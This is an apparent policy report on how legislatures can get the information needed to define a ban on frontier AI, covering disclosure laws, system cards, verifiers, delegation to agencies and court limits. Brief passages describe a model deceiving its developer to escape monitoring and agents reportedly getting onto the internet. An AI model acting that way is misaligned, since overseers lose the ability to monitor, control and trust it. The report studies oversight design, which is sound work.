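| Illinois audit | A summary and a redacted report | The redacted report | Same as the public |
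| State's yearly report on incidents | Usually | The agency writes it | Yes, without company names |

Someone drafting a ban on automated AI research would most want the internal-use summaries, but these are the hardest for a legislator to get. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made such assessments public. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* records that the legislature removed that provision to address opponents' concerns. Under the final law, the emergency office must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

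Legislators will automatically receive only the yearly reports. California's first is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. California's report must combine incidents and remove names. Since only a few companies build frontier models, it could be as brief as "three incidents, one during internal use", which wouldn't help legislators write a definition. The New York and Illinois reports could be more useful, because the agencies may add anything they consider relevant to safety and must recommend any changes they think the law needs.

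The definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's files. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Senator Sanders's office described OpenAI's agents getting onto the internet. If a similar event hurt nobody, OpenAI would have to report it only if it judged that the agents had deceived it and that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the legislators who wanted to ban that behavior might never hear of it.

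### What the European Union collects

The EU's AI Act gives officials more of the facts a drafter needs. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. American legislators had no such power and had to wait for Anthropic to volunteer that most of its 2026 models were below their threshold.

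A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet the Act's safety duties. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the code concentrates on four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, which includes how they have used it to develop other models. They report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The public gets summaries at most, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

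The European Parliament doesn't receive the companies' documents either, but it has a better indirect route to the information in them than the American legislatures do. The Commission, which can read the confidential reports, must consider once a year whether the list of banned practices in Article 5 needs changing and send its findings to Parliament and the EU's member governments. Legislators still have to trust the Commission's reading of the reports, since they can't check the evidence themselves.

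### Reading a system card as a drafter

Most of what legislators can read for themselves is in system cards, the long reports many developers publish with a new model. SB 53 lets companies use these cards to meet the duty to report at release. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test case because it is detailed and covers both hacking and AI research. Stronger models have since been released, but drafters still face much the same difficulties.

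The model solved nearly all the problems in Cybench, a set of practice hacking challenges, and 66% of the tasks in CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software. The two scores mean different things. On Cybench, Anthropic counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, while on CyberGym it allowed one attempt. For a model with a chance p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 30 is

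1 − (1 − p)^30

If p is 10%, this comes to about 96%. A model that fails most attempts can therefore get a nearly perfect score, so a statute that banned models scoring "above 90%" would mean little unless it fixed the number of attempts.

Anthropic also said the model had saturated its hacking tests, meaning the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. A legislator could still infer that a ban on systems capable of "hacking into computers" would probably have covered a product already on sale in February 2026. But a legislator who wanted to permit that model and ban models much better at hacking couldn't find the threshold in the card.

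For AI research, Anthropic's threshold at the time was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of AI software run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to about 40 hours of an expert's work. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with one set of tools and less than half that with the standard set. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, partly because none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's doubts about Anthropic's staff surveys also apply to this one.

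A statute that copied the 300-fold figure would ban a model that its own developer thought well short of a junior researcher, and would ban it only if the testers used the better tools. Copying the definition of a junior researcher's work would avoid that mistake, but whether a model met the definition would then depend largely on the opinions of employees of the company the law was meant to restrain.

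Each company uses its own scale, so reading more cards doesn't solve the problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives examples from 2025. OpenAI rated its model's cybersecurity risk "Medium". Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for a level at which a model cuts the cost of serious cyberattacks at least tenfold. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could tell from these statements which company's model was best at hacking. The report found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to human abilities, and described current testing methods as ad hoc.

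A drafter setting a threshold would want every company to run the same tasks with the same tools and number of attempts, and to report the result of each attempt. These individual results matter because a low score may reflect poor tools more than a weak model, as it did with Meta's 2024 hacking tests.

New York could order something like this without a new law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state's Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department would need staff who know which tests to require. Illinois will make companies provide machine-readable summaries, which will make the results easier to collect but can't make different tests comparable.

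### How much companies disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They give a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses well enough, such as where its training data came from. The 2025 edition covered 13 companies. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their main models, and the researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

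The average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, which Stanford Report's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall. The earlier averages were 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, according to a comment to California's experts from the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025). The fall is probably real, since companies have become more secretive in other ways too, but its size is doubtful because the 2025 edition used some new items and added companies that earlier editions had left out.

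Scores also vary widely around the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better, especially on disclosing what goes into building a model. On those items, four such companies earned about five times as many points as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM doesn't build the most capable models, so its openness is little help to someone drafting a ban on frontier work.

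The index can't show whether the new laws are working. It came out in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, and covered models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so the disclosures it measures were mostly voluntary. Companies also get credit for disclosing a fact whether or not it is useful for writing a law.

There is less evidence on compliance. The Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and California's first official summary hasn't appeared. The best-known dispute so far began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehavior by such a model, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards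 were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it believed the model couldn't. It also said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but sets no standard for what the framework must promise. For now, this gives companies a reason to write vaguely, which would leave legislators fewer precise thresholds to borrow. A company that promises to stop at a specific test score can break the law by continuing, but one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" can hardly break it. New York's requirement of detail should help a little.

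### Trade secrets and redactions

All three states let a company black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years. Companies often have legitimate reasons to remove material. For example, a detailed account of how a model broke into a practice network could help criminals.

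However, the same categories cover nearly everything a drafter would want to know. Khan, reviewing OpenAI's similar proposal for a federal law, calls them "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She proposes that companies file a confidential, complete version with a regulator, and that the law assign someone to settle disputes over redactions and specify which facts each report must contain. Congress could adopt these changes quickly, because frontier companies already write reports it could use as templates. Khan considers disclosure the part of OpenAI's plan closest to ready for use.

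Illinois comes closest to requiring an independent check. Its auditors may see unredacted documents, and the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, although the company pays the auditor's fee. But the auditors check whether the company has met the law's requirements, most of which concern the company's own framework, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak framework. The company also redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state. California's legislature dropped audits from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's dropped them from the RAISE Act.

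Members of the US congressional intelligence committees read classified documents in secure rooms, with the help of cleared staff. A committee drafting an AI ban could set up a similar system to read companies' unredacted reports, then publish only the threshold it chose. It would have to persuade other members to vote for that threshold without seeing all the reasons for it, as they already do for parts of the intelligence budget.

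### Employees as a source

Most of these laws depend on companies describing themselves accurately, so someone has to notice when they don't. AI Safety Newsletter expects California to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether companies are complying (*California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*).

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken any law. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way for other reasons.

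The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who sees something alarming may not qualify. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill. The protection applies to reports made to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to state legislators. An older California law protects any employee who testifies before a public body's hearing or inquiry, but only if the employee reasonably believes that the information shows a violation of a law. Neither law therefore gives much protection to an engineer who wants to tell a state senator that a legal practice is dangerous, which is information that someone drafting a new ban needs.

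New York's general employment law is better on this point. It protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and they may report it to Congress, a state legislature or any member of either. But most frontier developers are headquartered in California. Illinois's AI law adds confidential reporting channels and protections of its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report concerns to Congress.

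### Hearings, subpoenas and the Federal Trade Commission

A voluntary hearing lets a company choose its witness and prepare the answers. Even testimony under oath can fail to give legislators accurate information. In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Documents were much more useful. In 1998, a House committee published about 39,000 internal tobacco industry papers that it had obtained by subpoena, despite the companies' claims that the papers were confidential communications with lawyers.

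Congressional committees can demand AI companies' records in the same way, and a company can't automatically refuse because the records contain trade secrets. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings on AI and issue subpoenas ("The 2026 Midterms and AI," November 2026). State legislatures can also issue subpoenas. The main drawbacks are that a company can cause delay by challenging a subpoena in court and that the committee has to know what to ask for. If it demands everything about automated research, it could receive millions of pages, whereas the newest model's results on one named internal test might fit in a single table. An employee could save the committee months by telling it that the test exists.

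The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already used its own powers to demand documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents" (October 2026). The demand reportedly covered records of safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe" (October 2026).

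These demands could give the FTC records that no disclosure law covers, and federal law lets it share confidential material with a congressional committee if it notifies the company. But the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC's lawyers will look for differences between what a company knew and what it told customers. A company that was honest about a dangerous model may have little to hand over.

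Another FTC power, under section 6(b) of its founding Act, would suit a drafter better. It lets the agency order a group of companies to answer the same written questions without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC used it to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. It could also ask every frontier developer for the training compute of each model, the share of computing that goes to AI research, and the results of specified hacking tests. The answers would be far easier to compare than system cards. The partnership study took a year to produce a public report, so the FTC would have to work faster or share the answers with Congress as they arrived.

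## Handing the definition to an expert body

Under the disclosure laws, officials see more of what companies report than legislators do. A legislature could therefore state the harm it wants to prevent and let officials at a body with technical staff decide which models or activities are too dangerous, revising that decision as AI changes. Lawyers call this delegation, and legislatures do it often. For example, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality limits that protect public health with a margin of safety, and the agency set exact concentrations for six common pollutants.

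Delegation is the most direct answer to the claim that legislators can't get frontier AI expertise they can trust, because an agency can hire engineers and demand records. How much it helps depends on the powers the legislature grants and whether the agency has the staff to use them.

### From advice to the power to stop a model

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 operations. If an expert body decided from this that a threshold of 10^26 is too high, the consequences would differ greatly from one law to another.

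An advisory body would recommend changes to the definition and wait for the legislature to act. The June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act gave CAISI this role. According to the Cato Institute, CAISI would have suggested updates to terms such as "frontier model" and briefed Congress on companies' reports of risks and incidents. All the CAISI provisions would have expired after three years, which would at least have made Congress revisit the subject.

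California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions and recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it would be about six times too high by the time it took effect. The department could allow for this by recommending a lower threshold than it currently thinks necessary, though legislators might find that hard to defend.

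As Maldonado points out, the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by a "delegated act" and expressly mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament or the member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also send the Commission a formal alert about a particular model. The Commission can then designate that model as a systemic risk without changing the general threshold.

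The Commission can change which companies it supervises, but it can't add to the list of banned practices in Article 5. The EU's treaties allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law, so the ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent had to go through Parliament and the member governments. An American or British ban that let an agency define the prohibited system would delegate more than the EU has.

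The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the first version of H.R. 9925, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could "increase" the compute threshold of 10^26 by regulation but not lower it. The same clause requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency, which are the main reason to lower it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and records that the bill went to committee on 23 July.

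The drafters were probably worried that the law would come to cover too many models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That worry is sensible for a law about paperwork. In a ban, however, a power only to raise the threshold would let the Under Secretary release models from the prohibition but never add smaller, better-trained ones that had become just as dangerous. The Under Secretary must review the threshold only every two years, and a new one takes effect at least 180 days after publication. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it could fall about 88-fold between one review and the next change.

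The greatest power is to stop a particular model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The American government has been using a similar power without a law designed for it. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Later that summer, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then got approval for a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress.

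These episodes weaken the case against giving an agency such a power by statute. Officials were already deciding which models the public could use, with no published test for companies to meet. A statute could require written reasons, time limits and a way to challenge decisions in court.

### Three federal bills

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals of this kind. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. According to Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act had come out as a discussion draft the day before. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could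 keep its own definition if it thought the federal one too narrow.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verification organizations | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who sets the safety standard | Nobody sets a binding federal one | The regulator, through licensing | The government |
| How the government can block a model | In the July version, an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | By refusing the approval that every advanced model needs before release | The Commerce Secretary can stop a release or issue an emergency order |
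| Timing | In the July version, most rules within 180 days and company safety frameworks after a year | Approval comes before release | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The bills differ in who bears the burden when tests are inconclusive. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until somebody approves it, so the company waits. The July FRONTIER text requires the Secretary to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before issuing an emergency order, so the model stays available. Since tests can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, licensing is safer for the public but more expensive for companies. A legislator can choose between the two designs without understanding how the tests work.

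Licensing before release doesn't cover internal use. The SAFE AI Act has evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. The July FRONTIER text lets the Secretary suspend development and internal use as well as sales. Unless an emergency order provides otherwise, it also applies to any model made by modifying the banned one, so a company couldn't avoid the order by training the model a little more and renaming it.

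The SAFE AI Act delegates the most of the three. It leaves CAISI to decide on the safety standards and on whether to limit how fast capabilities grow. The sponsors want a law that is, in the words of Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, "built to adapt as the technology changes".

### Private verifiers and who pays them

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to check whether an AI developer meets safety requirements. Its role is similar to a financial auditor's, but AI safety does not yet have agreed standards like those used in accounting.

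Under the July FRONTIER text, an organization that wants a license as a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, its methods and how it will keep them up to date. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verifier. The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It reports at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't tone down the findings first. If the verifier finds a problem, the company has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that response is enough. Later regulations would settle when the company must follow the verifier's advice. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce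 Secretary within 72 hours.

Supporters of this model think the science is too young for a single official test. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favor of licensed verifiers, answers the suggestion that Congress simply fund CAISI to run the tests by arguing that "the tests don't exist yet". Several competing organizations might invent better tests than a single agency would. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, similarly dismisses attempts to write perfect rules and then freeze them.

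The developer chooses and pays the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Bullock expects auditors under the Illinois audit law to lower their standards as they compete to be the least bother to their customers. He thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest and licensing could prevent this.

There is good evidence that the problem is real and that rules can help. In an experiment published in 2013 in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported many readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their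 readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The July FRONTIER text adopts only part of this. It forbids a company to make an auditor's fee for the yearly compliance check depend on the result, and it leaves the conflict rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary. But the ordinary Gujarat auditors had a reason to report good results even without a bonus, because they wanted to be hired again the next year. A verifier would be under more pressure to please its clients because it would have very few possible customers. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so if the government licensed five verifiers, each would have one client on average, and losing that client could force it to close.

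The bill's other safeguards are weaker than they look. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the fault and the company ignored it. The threat of revocation is a strong incentive where failures are common, as in food hygiene, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go undetected for years. Most victims could not sue it either, because the bill gives licensed verifiers immunity except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The Under Secretary can, however, order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as the Gujarat regulator did, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

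Congress could fix most of this by having the agency assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. It could also replace them with a government-run assessment, which Khan suggests could be faster and more independent because there are so few laboratories to cover. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* treats CAISI and private verifiers as two of the strongest ways to vet a model.

This was also the main dispute in the Senate that autumn. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, with an appeal to a federal court, but they hadn't settled who would run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also proposed a federal role in testing, according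 to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the White House, without waiting for the Senate, had its "SI Force" give frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Staff, money and access

Khan notes that the effectiveness of a rule barring the sale of any model until CAISI has tested it depends on CAISI's ability to keep up. CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office do most of this work in the United States and Europe. The UK institute, which the government set up as a taskforce in 2023, tests frontier models and researches safeguards. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

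| Body | Money | Staff and pay | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year | Ordinary federal pay, which stops just short of $200,000 | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff, with packages up to about £145,000 | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 staff for all its work, on EU pay scales | A legal right to documents and model access, with fines since August 2026 |

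None of these bodies has all the staff, legal powers and money it needs. The British institute has the largest technical staff but no power to make a company cooperate or to stop a release. The AI Office has the legal powers, but its staff also promote AI in Europe, and only some of them assess frontier models. CAISI is the body American legislators most want to give new duties, but it has the least money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* criticizes past underinvestment in CAISI but also says the center's rigorous evaluations have won the respect of industry and government.

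The cost of assessing frontier models thoroughly is modest. Suppose five companies each finish a major model every two months, which makes 30 models a year, and that each assessment takes eight people six weeks. That is 1,440 weeks of work a year, enough for about 32 full-time testers. At $400,000 each for pay, equipment and overheads, they would cost around $13 million a year. These numbers are invented but plausible, and they leave out computing costs and the evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies. Even so, CAISI's current budget appears too small, and a few tens of millions of dollars would probably make a large difference.

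The June draft of the Great American AI Act went well beyond that. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* describes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, additional income from fees, and permission to pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale. The draft would only have authorized this spending, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

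Pay may be harder to fix than budgets. AI companies offer experienced researchers several times the top federal salary, often with shares that could be worth far more. The British institute has recruited well anyway, partly because it lets people work on unreleased models and publish what they find. A legislature can quickly give an agency the power to define a banned activity, but Bullock argues that the expertise to do it well takes years to build, which is a reason to start before Congress has agreed on the rules.

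### How American drug law adds to its banned list

The United States already has a criminal ban that an agency updates. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts dangerous drugs into five lists, called schedules, and lets the Attorney General add drugs to them. In practice the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) does this. Congress named the drugs it knew about and, instead of trying to describe every drug that chemists might invent, told the agency what to consider when adding others, including a drug's potential for abuse, its effects and the risk to public health.

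Before the DEA can permanently list a drug, the Act requires it to ask the health department for a scientific evaluation. The department's medical and scientific findings bind the DEA, and if the department recommends against listing the drug, the DEA can't list it. This keeps the agency that enforces the law from also deciding the science. An AI law could copy the arrangement by having CAISI judge what a model can do and leaving prosecutors to enforce the result.

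Underground chemists could produce new drugs faster than the government could permanently list them. In 1984 Congress therefore let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily, on 30 days' notice, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". A temporary listing now lasts two years and can be extended for a third. Making or selling the drug during that time is a serious crime.

Chemists could still change a molecule slightly and sell the new version before the DEA reacted. To stop this, the Analogue Act of 1986 backed up the precise list with a looser clause. It treats a substance intended for human consumption like a drug on the strictest schedule if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two strictest schedules and its actual or claimed effect is also similar.

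The clause made it riskier to sell near-copies, but it also led to disputes that the list had avoided. In 1992, a federal court in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to a stimulant called alphaethyltryptamine, and the judge noted that chemists had no agreed method for judging similarity. The DEA ended the dispute in 1993 by listing the drug by name.

Most other courts have upheld the Analogue Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court narrowed it in *McFadden v. United States*, which involved a man who sold "bath salts" with effects like cocaine's. Prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the substance was illegal, or knew the features that made it an analogue. This protects people who knew neither, but a careful chemist still can't tell from it which molecules are allowed.

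In 2018 the DEA temporarily banned every substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more specified changes to the molecule, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. A chemist can check whether a substance is covered without judging how similar it is to fentanyl. But the ban is over-inclusive, because it covers substances that nobody has tested and some that may be harmless or medically useful.

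An AI regulator's job would be harder than the DEA's in several ways. The DEA gets samples of new drugs from police seizures, but an AI regulator would need the company's cooperation or a legal right of access to examine a model. A drug also has one structure, which any competent laboratory can identify, while the abilities a model shows depend on how people test it. And the DEA usually acts after a drug has begun to hurt people, whereas supporters of a superintelligence ban want the regulator to act before any harm occurs.

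An agency could still follow the fentanyl approach by listing particular training methods or test results and defining a family around each, such as any model that passes a published replication test with up to 1% more training. A ban on anything "substantially similar to a prohibited system" would invite the same dispute that arose over alphaethyltryptamine, and experts agree even less on how to measure similarity between AI systems.

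### Capture and democratic control

Critics fear that companies would end up controlling the body meant to regulate them. Agencies depend on the industry for information, and their staff often come from it or hope to join it. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate, asking it to make sure that the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. The coalition called this a minimum requirement (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act doesn't meet it because the Act contains no binding federal standard.

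The companies have tried to shape these laws. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than under existing law. But Anthropic was lobbying Congress, so a legislature that keeps the definition to itself is open to the same pressure, and it has fewer engineers than an agency who could spot what a clause would do.

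Agencies also have defenses that legislatures lack. An American agency has to publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone and explain its final choice, and a court can strike down a poorly reasoned rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, as the SAFE AI Act would at AI companies, and moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. If CAISI wrote a capability-based definition "in consultation with the private sector," as Maldonado suggests, it would need similar protection, because companies know which definitions are workable but also which ones would not cover their next model.

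The objection about democracy is harder to answer, because some of the decisions in these bills aren't technical. Verifiers under the July FRONTIER text must judge whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people would cause 80 million deaths on average. It would still pass if the company could show that it would probably save 10 million lives a year for ten years, or 100 million in total. Many voters would reject that bargain, and expertise in machine learning doesn't give anyone special authority to accept it for them.

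Congress could decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, for instance by setting the highest probability of a mass-casualty accident that it will tolerate, and leave the agency to work out which models exceed it. Regulators of dams and nuclear plants already use such targets. Estimates of that probability would be far less reliable for AI models, but the agency would at least be answering a factual question.

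Legislators can also limit or withdraw the powers they delegate. The European Parliament can veto a change to the AI Act's threshold or revoke the Commission's power to make changes. The US Congress has less control, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a law. That normally needs the signature of the president, who will often support the agency's decision. Congress can get closer to the European system by requiring its approval before changes take effect, as Hawley's testing bill does for the definition of advanced AI, or by giving the delegated powers an expiry date. However, requiring approval brings back the delay that delegation was meant to remove.

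Political control of the agency is another worry. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who has no fixed term. Bullock observed that summer that the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. Agency leaders who don't believe in the danger could leave a ban in force but define the prohibited activities so narrowly that it stops nobody.

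### Eighteen months is a long time

Delegation begins slowly, although it is supposed to be faster than legislation. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect the Act's biggest problem. Supporters can reply that the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, and that a regulator needs time to hire people and write rules that survive in court.

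The private route may be no quicker. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had become law on 1 February 2027, the Under Secretary would have had until the end of July to write the licensing rules. If licensing the first verifier then took three months, the largest developers would have had another year to hire one, until the end of October 2028, almost 21 months after the Act became law. The first report could have come up to six months later.

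Drug law suggests a way to shorten the agency's rulemaking. Congress could write a crude interim definition into the statute, such as a compute threshold or a 60-day wait before companies use a new model for AI research, and let it lapse when the agency's own rule takes effect. Sanders and Casar do something similar with their pause on advanced systems, which lasts until a new department is ready. The companies would then have a reason to help the agency finish quickly. But an underfunded agency might never finish, which would leave the crude rule in place.

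### What American courts allow

An agency can use only the power that Congress gave it, and American courts have become stricter about this. The 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* arose because a fisheries agency made herring boat owners pay around $700 a day for the observers it put on board, although the statute didn't say who should pay. The Supreme Court used the case to end 40 years of deference to agencies and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves.

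This matters less for a well-drafted AI ban than people sometimes suggest. The Court also said that Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, and that judges should then respect the agency's choice as long as it stays within its limits and reasons properly. A statute that bans "dangerous frontier models" without defining the phrase would leave the definition to the courts, while one that bans models "that the Under Secretary lists by regulation" under stated criteria would leave it to the Under Secretary. Bullock makes a similar point about the June draft's audit rules, where he would rather the statute grant a clear enforcement power than rely on the agency to infer one.

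In a second 2024 decision, *Garland v. Cargill*, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's attempt to stretch an old definition. A federal law of 1934 covers guns that fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". For years the government told owners that bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun, were legal. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the government changed its reading and ordered owners to destroy or surrender them. The Court studied how the trigger moves and held that the new reading was wrong. The justices didn't dispute the danger, but the agency had no power to add a device that the definition left out. Similarly, if Congress banned AI above 10^26 operations and gave nobody the power to lower the number, an agency couldn't reach a more efficient model that fell below it by reinterpreting "operations".

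Congress must also give the agency some guidance, which the courts call an "intelligible principle". This requirement is weak. The Supreme Court has struck down only two laws for lacking such a principle, both in 1935, and it upheld another broad delegation in 2025. But several justices want a stricter test, and the Court is warier when an agency claims authority over a question of great economic importance. Whether to halt the training of frontier models is plainly such a question, so the statute should grant that power explicitly.

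Criminal penalties need the most care. An agency can't create a crime, but Congress can make it a crime to break an agency's rules. The Supreme Court has allowed this since a 1911 case about a shepherd who grazed his sheep on a federal forest reserve without a permit. In 1991 the Court applied the same principle to temporary drug listings. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had made a stimulant known as Euphoria while it was on the temporary list, and they argued that Congress had let the Attorney General write the criminal law. The justices unanimously upheld their convictions because the statute required the Attorney General to consider specific factors and allowed a temporary listing only to avoid an imminent hazard. They left open whether Congress must give more guidance for criminal rules than for civil ones.

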